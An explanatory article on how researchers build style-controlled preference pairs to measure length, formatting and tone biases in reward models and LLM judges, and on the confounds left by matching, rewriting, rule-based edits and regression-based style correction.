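# Confounds in constructing preference pairs for evaluating language models

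## What is a style-controlled comparison pair, and why build one?

A style-controlled comparison pair is two answers to the same prompt that should differ in only one feature of presentation, such as length or the use of lists. Researchers build these pairs to measure how much presentation affects the scores that automatic evaluators give language model outputs. Developers use these scores to train models and to compare finished ones. If an evaluator gives higher scores to answers with bullet points, training on those scores will tend to produce models that use bullet points even when they don't help the reader.

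### Evaluators and pairwise accuracy

The basic unit of data in this field is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking one of them as better. The answer marked better is called the chosen answer, and the other is the rejected answer. The label can come from a human vote, another language model, or a mechanical check such as running a program against its unit tests.

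From large collections of such pairs developers train reward models. A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that should predict human preference. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the usual recipe. An ordinary language model gets a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a score, and training pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

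P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score wouldn't change any probability. A score of 3.2 means nothing by itself, so anyone who studies a reward model has to work with comparisons.

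Reward models are mainly used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write answers that score well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists filtering training data and best-of-N sampling, where a system generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

An LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade answers, does a similar job without special training. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes judges that see one answer at a time, judges that rank a list, and pairwise judges, which pick the better of two. Pairwise judges can favour whichever answer comes first or second, so *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses a common remedy, showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results.

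Researchers usually summarise both kinds of evaluator with pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the evaluator ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes this as the primary metric for reward models in RLHF and attributes its popularity to convenience, since it requires only preference labels, not the true quality of an answer. Random guessing scores 50% on pairs and 25% on benchmarks that set one chosen answer against three rejected ones, as Malik and colleagues do.

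### What ordinary pairs leave open

Accuracy measures how often an evaluator picks the right answer, but not why. The two answers in an ordinary pair come from different models, or from separate attempts by the same model, and they differ in many ways at once. The correct answer may also be longer and better organised, and any of these differences could have determined the evaluator's choice.

Human votes raise the same problem, and a very large sample does not remove it. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two anonymous answers. After adjusting for which model wrote each answer, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in bold usage was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when bold was the only formatting feature in the analysis. Adding headers, lists, emoji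 and code blocks reduced the figure to 19%, and adding length and vocabulary reduced it to 11%. The size of the "bold effect" therefore depends on which other features the analyst measures. Even the remaining 11% could arise because voters like bold text for its own sake or because better answers tend to have clearer structure. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating these explanations requires an experiment that varies presentation while keeping the content fixed.

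Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and no points for using a list. In the dataset, 80% of the answers with a list are correct, compared with 50% of the answers without one. An analyst who wants to know whether using a list raises the reward model's score takes the average score of each group and subtracts. The difference is 0.3, even though lists have no effect on the score.

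| Answers compared | Mean score with list | Mean score without list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Correct only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing all the answers gives a list effect of 0.3, although the true effect is 0. Correctness is the confound here, meaning a difference between the answers, other than the one under study, that can also change the score. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error. A confound can also hide a real effect. If the reward model did add 0.3 for lists, and the two percentages were swapped so that 50% of the list answers and 80% of the others were correct, both groups would average 0.8 and the comparison would show no list effect.

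Splitting the data by correctness, as in the lower rows of the table, works in the toy case because there is only one confound and the analyst knows what it is. With real answers, the analyst has no complete list of confounds. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, call the simple subtraction the naive method. In their example, the negative answers in a dataset also have more typos and sloppier formatting, so the subtraction measures those differences too and can show a large effect of sentiment even when the reward model's scores don't depend on sentiment.

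This happened in Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a public benchmark for reward models and LLM judges that Frick, Li and colleagues introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). For one part, they had four language models answer each question 32 times, checked every answer mechanically, and paired correct answers with incorrect ones. They preferred natural mistakes to deliberately damaged answers partly because damaged answers might carry hidden confounds.

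Natural mistakes can also be confounded with length. In *WorldPM*, a study of large-scale preference modelling, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) noticed erratic results on the section built from MBPP-Plus, a collection of programming problems. They computed the correlation between which answer in a pair was correct and which was longer. It was between −0.133 and +0.047 for three of the four models that had written the answers, but −0.619 for Claude-3-Haiku, so the shorter answer was usually the correct one. If the order of the answers within each pair is random, a correlation of −0.619 means that always picking the shorter answer is right about 81% of the time. Wang and colleagues excluded the Claude-3-Haiku pairs.

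The original PPE results also show a trace of this. Frick and colleagues list a NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, favours the longer answer. It scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on four of the five sections, close to chance, and 0.31 on MBPP-Plus. Reversing its choices on MBPP-Plus would give about 0.69, better than all but one of the fifteen real evaluators in the table. On this section, a preference for shorter or longer answers could therefore make an evaluator look better or worse at judging code than it is.

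### The counterfactual pair and the treatment effect

What the naive comparison lacks is the same answer in both states. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) framed the idea with complaints: how fast would the reply to a complaint come if someone could make that complaint polite and keep its topic, its sentiment and every other property as they were? Applied to language model answers, this gives the counterfactual pair, an ideal pair whose members differ in the target attribute (the one property under study) and in nothing else. Reber and colleagues use it to define the treatment effect of an attribute on a reward model:

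E[R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0))]

- x is the prompt.
- Y(1) is the answer with the target attribute, for instance with its points set out as a list.
- Y(0) is the same answer without it, so the same points in running text.
- R(x, Y) is the score that the reward model gives to answer Y for prompt x.
- E stands for the average over all prompts and answers in the population of interest.

In the toy case, the formula correctly gives an average of 0, because both members of every pair are correct or both are wrong, making each difference 1 − 1 or 0 − 0. The main advantage of this design is that nobody has to know in advance that correctness was the confound, since anything the two members share cancels in the subtraction. The definition also extends to LLM judges, with a preference between two answers in place of a difference in scores.

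The average effect depends on which answers go into it. Removing lists from answers that had them may have a different size of effect than adding lists to answers that had none, since the two groups of answers cover different material. Reber and colleagues therefore define a separate effect for each group, and they find that the values can differ substantially. Anyone who reports a single figure for "the effect of lists" should state which answers it averages over.

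A dataset contains only one member of each counterfactual pair. If a model wrote its answer with a list, for example, someone has to make the version without one, usually by asking a language model to rewrite the original.

### Testing for invariance and for sensitivity

Researchers use style-controlled pairs in two kinds of test. An invariance test keeps the content the same and varies the style. A reward model should give both versions the same score, and a judge that compares each version with a third answer should reach the same verdict both times. A sensitivity test makes one answer wrong, and the evaluator should prefer the correct one regardless of style. The tester can style the pair to favor either answer, for example by giving the wrong one headings and extra length.

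Passing an invariance test is no evidence that a judge will pass a sensitivity test, or vice versa. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, prove that any combination of invariance and sensitivity is possible, from perfect on both to zero on both. A judge that always returns the same verdict has perfect invariance, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has perfect sensitivity, but both are useless. The two requirements come from earlier work by Ribeiro and colleagues on testing language systems in general. Chen and colleagues applied them to seven LLM judges that had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. With the judges set to an invariance of at least 0.90, they kept their verdict in 94.5% of cases where an edit left the right verdict unchanged, but changed it in only 31.9% of cases where an edit changed the right verdict.

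Invariance tests can also detect a style bias of any size, whereas a sensitivity test that sets style against the right answer detects only a bias big enough to overturn the verdict. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for correctness and 0.4 for a list. It fails every invariance test on lists, yet in a sensitivity test it always picks the right answer, even when only the wrong answer has a list, because the point for correctness outweighs the list bonus. If the list bonus were 1.2, the wrong answer with a list would beat the right answer without one.

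When a program can check whether an answer is correct, researchers can test the effects of both correctness and style using versions of the same answer. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) took 100 correct answers in each of four domains, including arithmetic problems and short programs, and made three variants of each. The first used a fixed rule to make the answer wrong with the smallest possible edit, such as changing "equals" to "does not equal" in code. The second added a comment-like prefix to the correct answer, and the third combined both edits. With all four versions, researchers can average the effect of correctness over both styles, and the effect of the prefix over correct and wrong answers. Errors lowered the reward in every domain, and by more than the prefix changed it.

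Other benchmarks look for unedited pairs in which style and quality conflict. Arena-StyleConflict, one of the test sets in *BiasReducer* (2026), holds 1,000 pairs from a public voting site in which the answer that lost the human vote is at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and has at least as much formatting. RM-Bench, a benchmark of style variants, also has a hard setting in which style works against quality. Found pairs consist of real answers, but the two answers differ in content in many ways. If an evaluator prefers the longer one, we cannot tell from the pair whether length or content was the reason.

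### Changing one property at a time

A style-controlled pair depends on changing one property of a text and leaving the rest alone, and nobody can be sure of having done that. Swapping one operator in a program comes close, but turning three paragraphs into a list or making an answer friendlier changes most of the sentences, which can alter other properties too.

Isolating one property of a text is difficult partly because properties tend to occur together. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, give the example of machine-written texts with factual errors, which may also contain inflammatory language. A study of how readers react to the errors can then end up measuring their reaction to the tone as well. To isolate one property, a researcher must hold everything else in the text constant. Lin and colleagues show that "everything else" can only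 be approximated, and that whatever the approximation leaves out can bias the estimate. For some properties, it is hard even to imagine a pair of texts that differ in nothing else. *Text-Transport* (2023) points out that optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, and that an effect of optimism without the positive emotion may be difficult to interpret.

Evaluators can also confound a comparison. *Compared to What?* (2026), which studies edits to prompts, warns that a model may react to any change of wording, even one that preserves the meaning. A shift in output after a targeted edit is therefore weak evidence about the targeted feature, unless meaning-preserving edits of the same kind produce clearly smaller shifts.

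The rewriter, the language model that produces the second version, also makes changes that nobody requested. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos while rewriting for some other attribute. Such changes bring back the problem that the pairs were supposed to remove. For example, the toy reward model gives 1 point for correctness and nothing for lists. If a rewriter turns 100 plain answers into lists and also corrects a mistake in 10 of them, the average score rises by 0.1, and the reward model appears to favor lists.

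## How are such pairs made?

Besides using a rewriter, researchers make style-controlled pairs by selecting existing answers that happen to match, having a model write new answers in different styles, applying fixed edits with a program, or editing by hand. Others leave ordinary pairs unchanged and correct for style statistically after collecting the verdicts. Each method leaves a different confound, and many benchmarks combine several methods.

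### Selecting answers that already match

The easiest method starts from a large collection of ordinary pairs and keeps those whose answers are alike in some measurable way. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used it as a first step in building JudgeBiasBench, a test set covering 12 biases. They drew pairs from a collection with human preference labels and, for every bias except length bias, discarded those in which the rejected answer was more than twice as long as the chosen one.

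This limit removes only extreme cases, so a rejected answer of 390 words can still be paired with a chosen answer of 200. The limit applies to the original answers, and Zhou and colleagues edited many of the pairs afterwards, so a final pair can exceed it.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which has stricter rules. It tests taste in creative writing, so its makers wanted pairs in which neither errors nor length revealed the better text. Twenty models wrote five answers to each prompt, and an automatic filter removed the roughly 15% of answers that had bad grammar, contained factual inconsistencies or ignored the prompt. Annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better answer, the scores were at least one point apart, and the lengths did not differ significantly.

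*Beyond Correctness* describes the resulting pairs as matched for length, but it reports that the chosen English answers average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 962 and 792, so a minority of very long texts causes much of the difference. These figures don't show how often the chosen answer is the longer one in its pair, which is what would help or hurt an evaluator that favors longer answers.

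Even perfect matching equalizes only the measured features, so two 500-word stories can still differ in plot, vocabulary and structure. Matching also changes which answers remain in the test. If good answers are usually longer, pairs of equal length are the unusual cases in which the good answer was brief or the bad one was padded. An evaluator may behave differently on typical pairs.

### Writing new answers in different styles

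Another method is to ask for the styles directly. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to what different users ask for. For each of 1,097 prompts, language models wrote four answers in four different styles. Each style was defined by a profile that set five properties (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure) on five-level scales. Any two profiles had to be at least 8 levels apart in total. Since one property can contribute at most 4 levels, any two answers to the same prompt differ in at least two properties by design.

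A model then read all four answers and wrote a new prompt to suit each one. In one example, the original question asks what armed robbery is. The formal, terse answer defines it in two sentences as an offence distinguished by a firearm or other deadly weapon. The casual, verbose answer describes someone waving a gun in a bank, explains that the robber must intend to steal, and includes even a toy gun if the robber uses it to intimidate. The answers differ in content as well as tone, and they seem to disagree about whether the weapon must be deadly.

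The prompt for the casual answer asks for an explanation for teenagers, with examples they can relate to. A reward model could choose correctly just because that answer contains an example. Answers in the benchmark also vary in length, from an average of 528 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the tersest to 1,117 for the most verbose.

Zhou and Li had two language models rate how consistent the four answers were in meaning, and they checked mathematics and code mechanically. They write that the benchmark "varies only stylistic dimensions", but the answers in the armed-robbery example also differ in content. That difference matters less for their own purpose, since a user who asks for a verbose answer probably wants more content. But anyone who reused the pairs to measure the effect of tone or length would also be measuring the effect of content.

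### Rewriting a finished answer

A rewriter starts from an existing text, so most of the content should carry over without being specified. The model is instructed to change one property and leave the rest alone. RM-Bench also uses a language model to produce its style variants.

In JudgeBiasBench, Gemini-2.0-Flash edits both answers in a pair, removing the target attribute from the chosen answer and adding it to the rejected one. Zhou and colleagues do this for seven attributes, including length, formatting, confident wording and references to authority. Their example of a reference to authority uses the question of whether 0.9 or 0.11 is greater. The correct answer simply states that 0.9 is greater, while the wrong answer cites the "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy (Vol. 4)". If a judge picked the correct answer before the edit but picks the wrong one afterward, the citation presumably caused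 the switch.

Some of these attributes are hard to separate from content. A citation is a claim, and in this case a false one. In the example for concreteness (specific detail), the wrong answer adds that 0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90. This is a second error, so the edit makes the answer worse as well as more specific.

To catch failed rewrites, Zhou and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, compare the edited answers, and they kept a pair only if its choice matched the original human preference. Of the 500 pairs for each bias, they kept 291 for length and 397 for emotional tone. The filter doesn't check whether each rewrite preserves the content of its original. If the rewriter dropped a useful paragraph from the chosen answer, the pair would stay in the test as long as Gemini-2.5-Pro still preferred that answer. The filter also removes pairs in which the added attribute led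 Gemini-2.5-Pro to prefer the rejected answer, and those may be the pairs most likely to mislead other models.

The results suggest that the edits did more than make wrong answers tempting. Zhou and colleagues report the share of initially correct verdicts that turn wrong after the edit. Their supplementary counts also include wrong verdicts that became right, which should be rare if an edit only favors the wrong answer. For the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, 270 verdicts went from right to wrong, but 200 of the 591 initially wrong verdicts became right. The model may penalize some of the added attributes, such as flattery. The filter, which favors pairs with a clear winner, and off-target changes are two other possible causes, and the counts are not enough to tell the three apart.

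Editing both answers has an advantage over editing only one, because any habit the rewriter has, such as correcting typos, affects both.

### Inserting text and editing by rule

A program can apply the same edit to every answer and leave everything else unchanged. To test for gender and race bias, Zhou and colleagues put a sentence such as "I am a woman" in front of the chosen answer and left the rejected answer as it was. In the race test, one reward model, a version of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, then reversed 55% of its initially correct verdicts. Zhou and colleagues attribute such results to discriminatory associations, but a reward model might also lower the score of an answer that opens with any irrelevant sentence. Comparing several identities with each other, and with a neutral sentence of the same length, would separate the two effects.

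Programs can also make small changes that most readers wouldn't count as changes to the content. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes affect LLM judges that look for social bias. Each item describes two people and asks a loaded question, such as which of two employees lacked stamina. A language model answered the question, and the judge decided whether the response pointed to one of the two people or to neither. The researchers introduced typos, used informal spelling or removed punctuation in 3,822 responses, then compared each judge's verdicts on the original and altered versions.

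In the typo condition, each word had a 30% chance of selection, and the program replaced, swapped or deleted letters in the selected words. This is how often the judges changed their verdicts:

| Judge | Verdicts changed | From neither to one person | From one person to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |

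The remaining changes went from one person to the other. For three of the four judges, typos pushed verdicts toward naming a person, so the errors do not average out. For GPT-5.4, the difference between the two directions could be due to chance. Removing punctuation had a smaller effect on Llama-3.1-8B, changing 4.3% of its verdicts.

Ryu and colleagues tested judgments of single passages, not comparisons of quality, so the effect may be larger or smaller in preference pairs. Given their result, it is still risky to assume that a difference in spelling or punctuation is harmless, including one that a rewriter introduces by tidying up.

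Editing by rule can also change a passage's meaning. Ryu and colleagues designed their rules to preserve meaning but did not check the edited passages. In one of their examples, at the strongest noise setting, a deleted letter turns "know" into "now". The rule for informal spelling sometimes adds "idk", short for "I don't know", which makes a statement less certain. Neither problem is likely to explain the 240-to-2 split, since the typo condition adds no such phrases and used a milder noise setting. The bigger limitation is that rules can make only some kinds of edits. A program can strip out bold type, but no simple rule makes an answer friendlier or more concise.

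### Editing by hand

A person can make changes that no rule covers and check the meaning at the same time, but this takes a lot of work. Zhou and colleagues describe EvalBiasBench, a benchmark with 80 hand-crafted items for six biases. That is about 13 items per bias, so one item changes the accuracy for its bias by about 8 percentage points.

It can also be unclear what a carefully edited pair measures. One of the six categories is "familiar knowledge bias", a supposed preference for answers that resemble common knowledge. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there." The chosen answer explains that the awkward silence remained, and the rejected one says the person tried to break the ice. Picking the rejected answer could reflect a bias toward the familiar idiom or just a failure to interpret the sentence correctly. Zhou and colleagues count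 such cases as errors of understanding, not bias.

### The order of the answers

If one style always comes first, a pairwise judge's preference for the first or second answer is confounded with its preference for a style. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two versions of an answer to each of 50 questions, one in plain prose and one in Markdown (plain-text codes for headings, bold type and lists). The Markdown version always came first in the original data.

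Soumik's style-bias score is the share of verdicts for the Markdown version minus the share for the prose version. Suppose a judge ignores formatting but picks the first answer 70% of the time. If the Markdown version always comes first, the judge scores 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 and appears to favor Markdown. If the prose version always comes first, the judge scores −0.4. Averaging the two scores gives the correct value of 0.

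In a revision, Soumik added 50 mirrored pairs with the prose version first and averaged the results. The preference for Markdown remained: +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

When Soumik gave the judges two identical answers, order seemed to matter little (position bias was at most 0.04), but a judge can easily call identical answers a tie. Soumik also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 400 ordinary pairs with human labels from MT-Bench. It declared 12 ties when it saw each pair once. When it saw each pair in both orders and Soumik counted differing verdicts as ties, the number rose to 54.

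The effect also varies widely between judges. When Zhou and colleagues moved the chosen answer from first place to second, GPT-3.5-Turbo reversed 52.8% of its correct verdicts and Claude-3.7-Sonnet 9.6%.

### Expansion and truncation pairs

Soumik also built two sets of pairs to separate a preference for longer answers from a preference for complete ones. For the 50 expansion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash lengthened short answers, from an average of 64 words to 178, by adding detail but no new facts. For the 25 truncation pairs, a program cut thorough answers at a sentence boundary, reducing the average from 485 words to 182.

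A judge that favors length alone would choose the longer answer in both sets. One that judges content would choose the complete answer in the truncation pairs, but in the expansion pairs it would rate the two as tied or choose the shorter one. Both judges would choose the same answer in the truncation pairs, so detecting a length bias also requires the expansion pairs.

All five judges picked the complete answer in at least 88% of the truncation pairs. On the expansion pairs, Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) favored the longer answer. GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) did not, although −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs.

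Both sets have flaws. In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. An earlier analysis used the position of the answers to decide which was longer, so it counted some votes for the shorter answer as votes for the longer one. Soumik corrected this by counting the words, but the paper's main claims still include a preference for short answers across all models, apparently left over from the old scoring. Even after the correction, the longer answer in those 16 pairs is the original, so the score mixes reactions to padding with reactions to condensing.

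Soumik calls the added material mostly filler because of how the model produced it, but reports no separate check. If some of it was useful explanation, part of the preference for longer answers was reasonable. In the truncation pairs, the complete answer always came first. The cut answer may also end abruptly, and a judge could notice that without comparing the content.

### Adjusting for style afterwards

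Instead of constructing pairs, an analyst can collect verdicts on ordinary answers and estimate how much style contributed. Chatbot Arena, the public site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, introduced such a correction in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It extends the Bradley–Terry model, written here in log-odds, the logarithm of P/(1 − P):

log-odds(A beats B) = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

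- β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, which determine the ranking.
- z₁ to z₄ are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold elements and lists.
- γ₁ to γ₄ are the effects of these differences on the vote, which the regression estimates together with the strengths.

LMSYS divides each difference by the total for both answers. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or about 0.02, whereas answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or about 0.33. LMSYS then normalizes these values so that the effects are comparable.

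Length had by far the largest effect, at 0.249. The effect of lists was 0.111 when the regression included only formatting, but 0.031 once it also included length. The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a similar correction to an LLM judge. In AlpacaEval, the judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the correction fits a regression that predicts the verdict from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. It then sets the length difference to zero, predicts every verdict again and averages the predictions. The average estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot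 Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

These methods avoid the rewriter's mistakes, but a regression can only separate the features it contains. Suppose voters care about facts and not at all about length:

log-odds(A beats B) = 0.5 × (extra facts in A)

Suppose also that answers contain, on average, one more fact for every additional 100 words. A regression that includes length but not facts will estimate that 100 extra words add roughly 0.5 to the log-odds, because length is its only proxy for the number of facts. If a model's answers are typically 200 words longer than a rival's and contain two more facts, its true advantage is 1.0 in log-odds, so it wins about 73% of the time. Correcting for length attributes this entire advantage to length and rates the two models as equal.

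LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) provides a way to gauge how much the problem matters. GPT-4 answered the AlpacaEval questions under different instructions, and people compared its answers with reference answers of similar length. Their judgments approximate what length control tries to estimate.

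| Instruction to GPT-4 | Length-controlled win rate | Human win rate at similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Improve quality | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The correction did well on the detailed answers but did not detect the advantage of the answers that GPT-4 had tried to improve. One would expect this if the improvements also made the answers longer. The comparison is inexact because the human figures rely on different reference answers.

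A regression also needs data from the conditions it predicts. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, there are no data on how it performs at equal length, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. The corrected win rate is then an extrapolation. One model's answers in that paper grew by an average of 1,883 characters after training, and the paper warns that the model's corrected win rate may be inaccurate.

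The analyst also has to decide what counts as style. Chatbot Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that corrects for length, formatting and loading time. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also announced that the search ranking would go back to having no style correction by default, because style affected votes on search answers differently. Arena publishes rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents.

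| Method | What it holds fixed | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting matched answers | The measured features, within the chosen limits | All other content and style |
| Writing new answers | The question, and sometimes the final result | Facts, examples, length and emphasis |
| Rewriting an answer | Most of the content, if the rewriter follows instructions | Any change the rewriter makes unasked |
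| Inserting text or editing by rule | Everything the rule doesn't touch | Side effects of the edit, such as an irrelevant opening or a changed word |
| Editing by hand | Whatever the editor notices and preserves | The editor's oversights, and chance, because the sets are small |
| Adjusting afterwards | The features in the regression, if their effects have the assumed form | Content that varies with those features, and any style not included |

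## What else changes when a model rewrites an answer?

A model that rewrites an answer to change one attribute may also alter the answer's facts, the certainty and scope of its claims, its tone, its errors and its author's voice. Any of these unintended changes can affect a verdict. Reading a sample of rewrites will usually confirm that the target attribute changed, but Reber and colleagues warn that this is less effective at catching unintended changes.

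### Kinds of off-target change

The radiology example below comes from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and the essays on self-driving cars come from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). The other examples are GPT-4o rewrites from Reber and colleagues.

| Change | Request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts dropped | Revise the essay | Four specific objections to self-driving cars | The technology "is imperfect" and needs development and regulation |
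| Facts added | Make it more positive | A question about what the user means by "task rabbit" | An explanation of the service Task Rabbit |
| Certainty raised | Paraphrase | Lung disease is one possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray | Lung disease is the explanation |
| Certainty lowered | Shorten | Foil "will definitely keep them from heating" | Foil "can keep them from heating up" |
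| Scope widened | Expand the essay | "we are always looking for the 'next thing'" | The pursuit of technology "drives innovation across industries" |
| Tone shifted | Shorten | "you would just end up with a hurricane full of radioactive dust" | "would only spread radioactive debris without stopping it" |
| Error repaired | Lengthen | "keep them form heating" | "keep them from heating" |
| Voice replaced | Expand the essay | "some futuristic fabrication from Back to the Future" | "what once seemed like futuristic fiction" |

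One rewrite can make several of these changes, and a chain of rewrites can add more. Both foil examples come from the same answer. GPT-4o corrected the typo when it lengthened the answer, then weakened the claim when it shortened the result. A reward model's scores for these versions may reflect spelling and certainty as well as length.

In the Task Rabbit example, the score from the reward model ArmoRM rose from 0.077 for the original to 0.108 for the rewrite. This is only weak evidence that ArmoRM favors positive wording, because the rewrite also includes an explanation of something that was only a question in the original.

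Rewrites can lose a lot of detail and still look acceptable. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) used rewritten news articles to test how models react to style. The rewrites kept only about 52% of the named entities (such as people, places and organizations), and the average length fell from 231 words to 139. Yet nine of the ten rewrites reviewed manually preserved the key facts well enough for the purpose. Numbers survived better in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), which checked 91,953 rewritten abstracts from 23 model versions. For every version, at least half of the rewrites kept every number in the original.

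### When the new attribute contradicts the rest of the answer

Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o turn negative film reviews into positive ones. One reviewer, who claims to be kind, gave a film "a 2 instead of a 1" and called it the worst movie. GPT-4o changed only "worst" to "best" in this passage, so the reviewer now calls the film the best movie but still considers a 2 generous.

The edit is very small, but it makes a coherent review contradict itself. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for positive sentiment and subtracts 0.3 for a contradiction. The rewrite then scores only 0.2 higher, so the test underestimates the effect of sentiment by more than half. Raising the rating to 9 would fix the contradiction, but it would also change a fact. That change is off-target unless "sentiment" includes the rating.

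A heavier edit causes different problems. Another reviewer expected the cast's acting instructors to interrupt the film and apologize. In the positive version, the reviewer is amazed that the instructors "could have crafted such unique performances", which is more or less coherent but loses the joke.

Changing the sentiment of a factual answer can also make it false. GPT-4o made one answer negative by changing what a criminal justice degree is "able" to do into what it is "unable" to do. ArmoRM's score for the answer fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The score may have fallen because the wording was negative, or because the answer was now wrong or useless.

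### People and models revising the same essays

Comparing a model's rewrite with a person's revision of the same draft helps show how much of the rewrite is unnecessary. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT, about self-driving cars. An expert had commented on each first draft, and the student had then revised it. They gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with prompts that ranged from asking for a general revision to asking for only minimal edits or grammar corrections.

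They compared the drafts using embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then reduced each list to two dimensions and plotted the essays as points. The students' revisions moved the points a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into an area that contained no human essays. The shifts were still large when the prompt asked only for minimal edits.

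Word counts show the same pattern:

| Change from the first draft | Students | Models, general revision | Models, minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% | Down 40–60% | Down 31–56% |
| Adjectives | Typically under 5% | Up 57–90% | Up 40–87% |

In general revisions, the models also used 37–54% more positive words and 24–38% more negative ones, so the essays became more emotional.

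The expert comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so the models may have made some of their changes in response to the comments. But the students had the same comments and changed much less. The shifts in emotional language were also larger when the models did not see the comments.

The embedding results don't show which claims changed. Embeddings reflect vocabulary and style as well as meaning, so a set of essays could move in the same direction just because they all became more formal. The plot may also exaggerate how uniform the changes are, since it shows only the two dimensions with the most variation.

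A serious change in meaning can also shift an embedding only slightly. One student wrote that America is perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America is not ready. This reverses the student's premise, although most of the words are similar. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) compared general-purpose similarity measures with scores based on specific contents, such as the quantities in a recipe. The general measures explained at most 25% of the variation in the specific scores.

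Abdulhai and colleagues report that models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, but they base this on a qualitative reading of examples. Their numbers are stronger evidence for a common change in style than for a common change in opinion.

### Certainty can rise or fall

Belem and colleagues measured changes in certainty directly. Five models paraphrased 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models also rewrote the findings as newspaper copy and the radiology sentences in plain language for patients. An LLM judge saw each rewrite and its original in both orders and decided which expressed more certainty.

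Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences, depending on the model. The highest rate for newspaper copy was 75%, and the rates for radiology sentences were 13% to 38%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but Llama 3.3 70B lowered it more often than it raised it in the radiology sentences.

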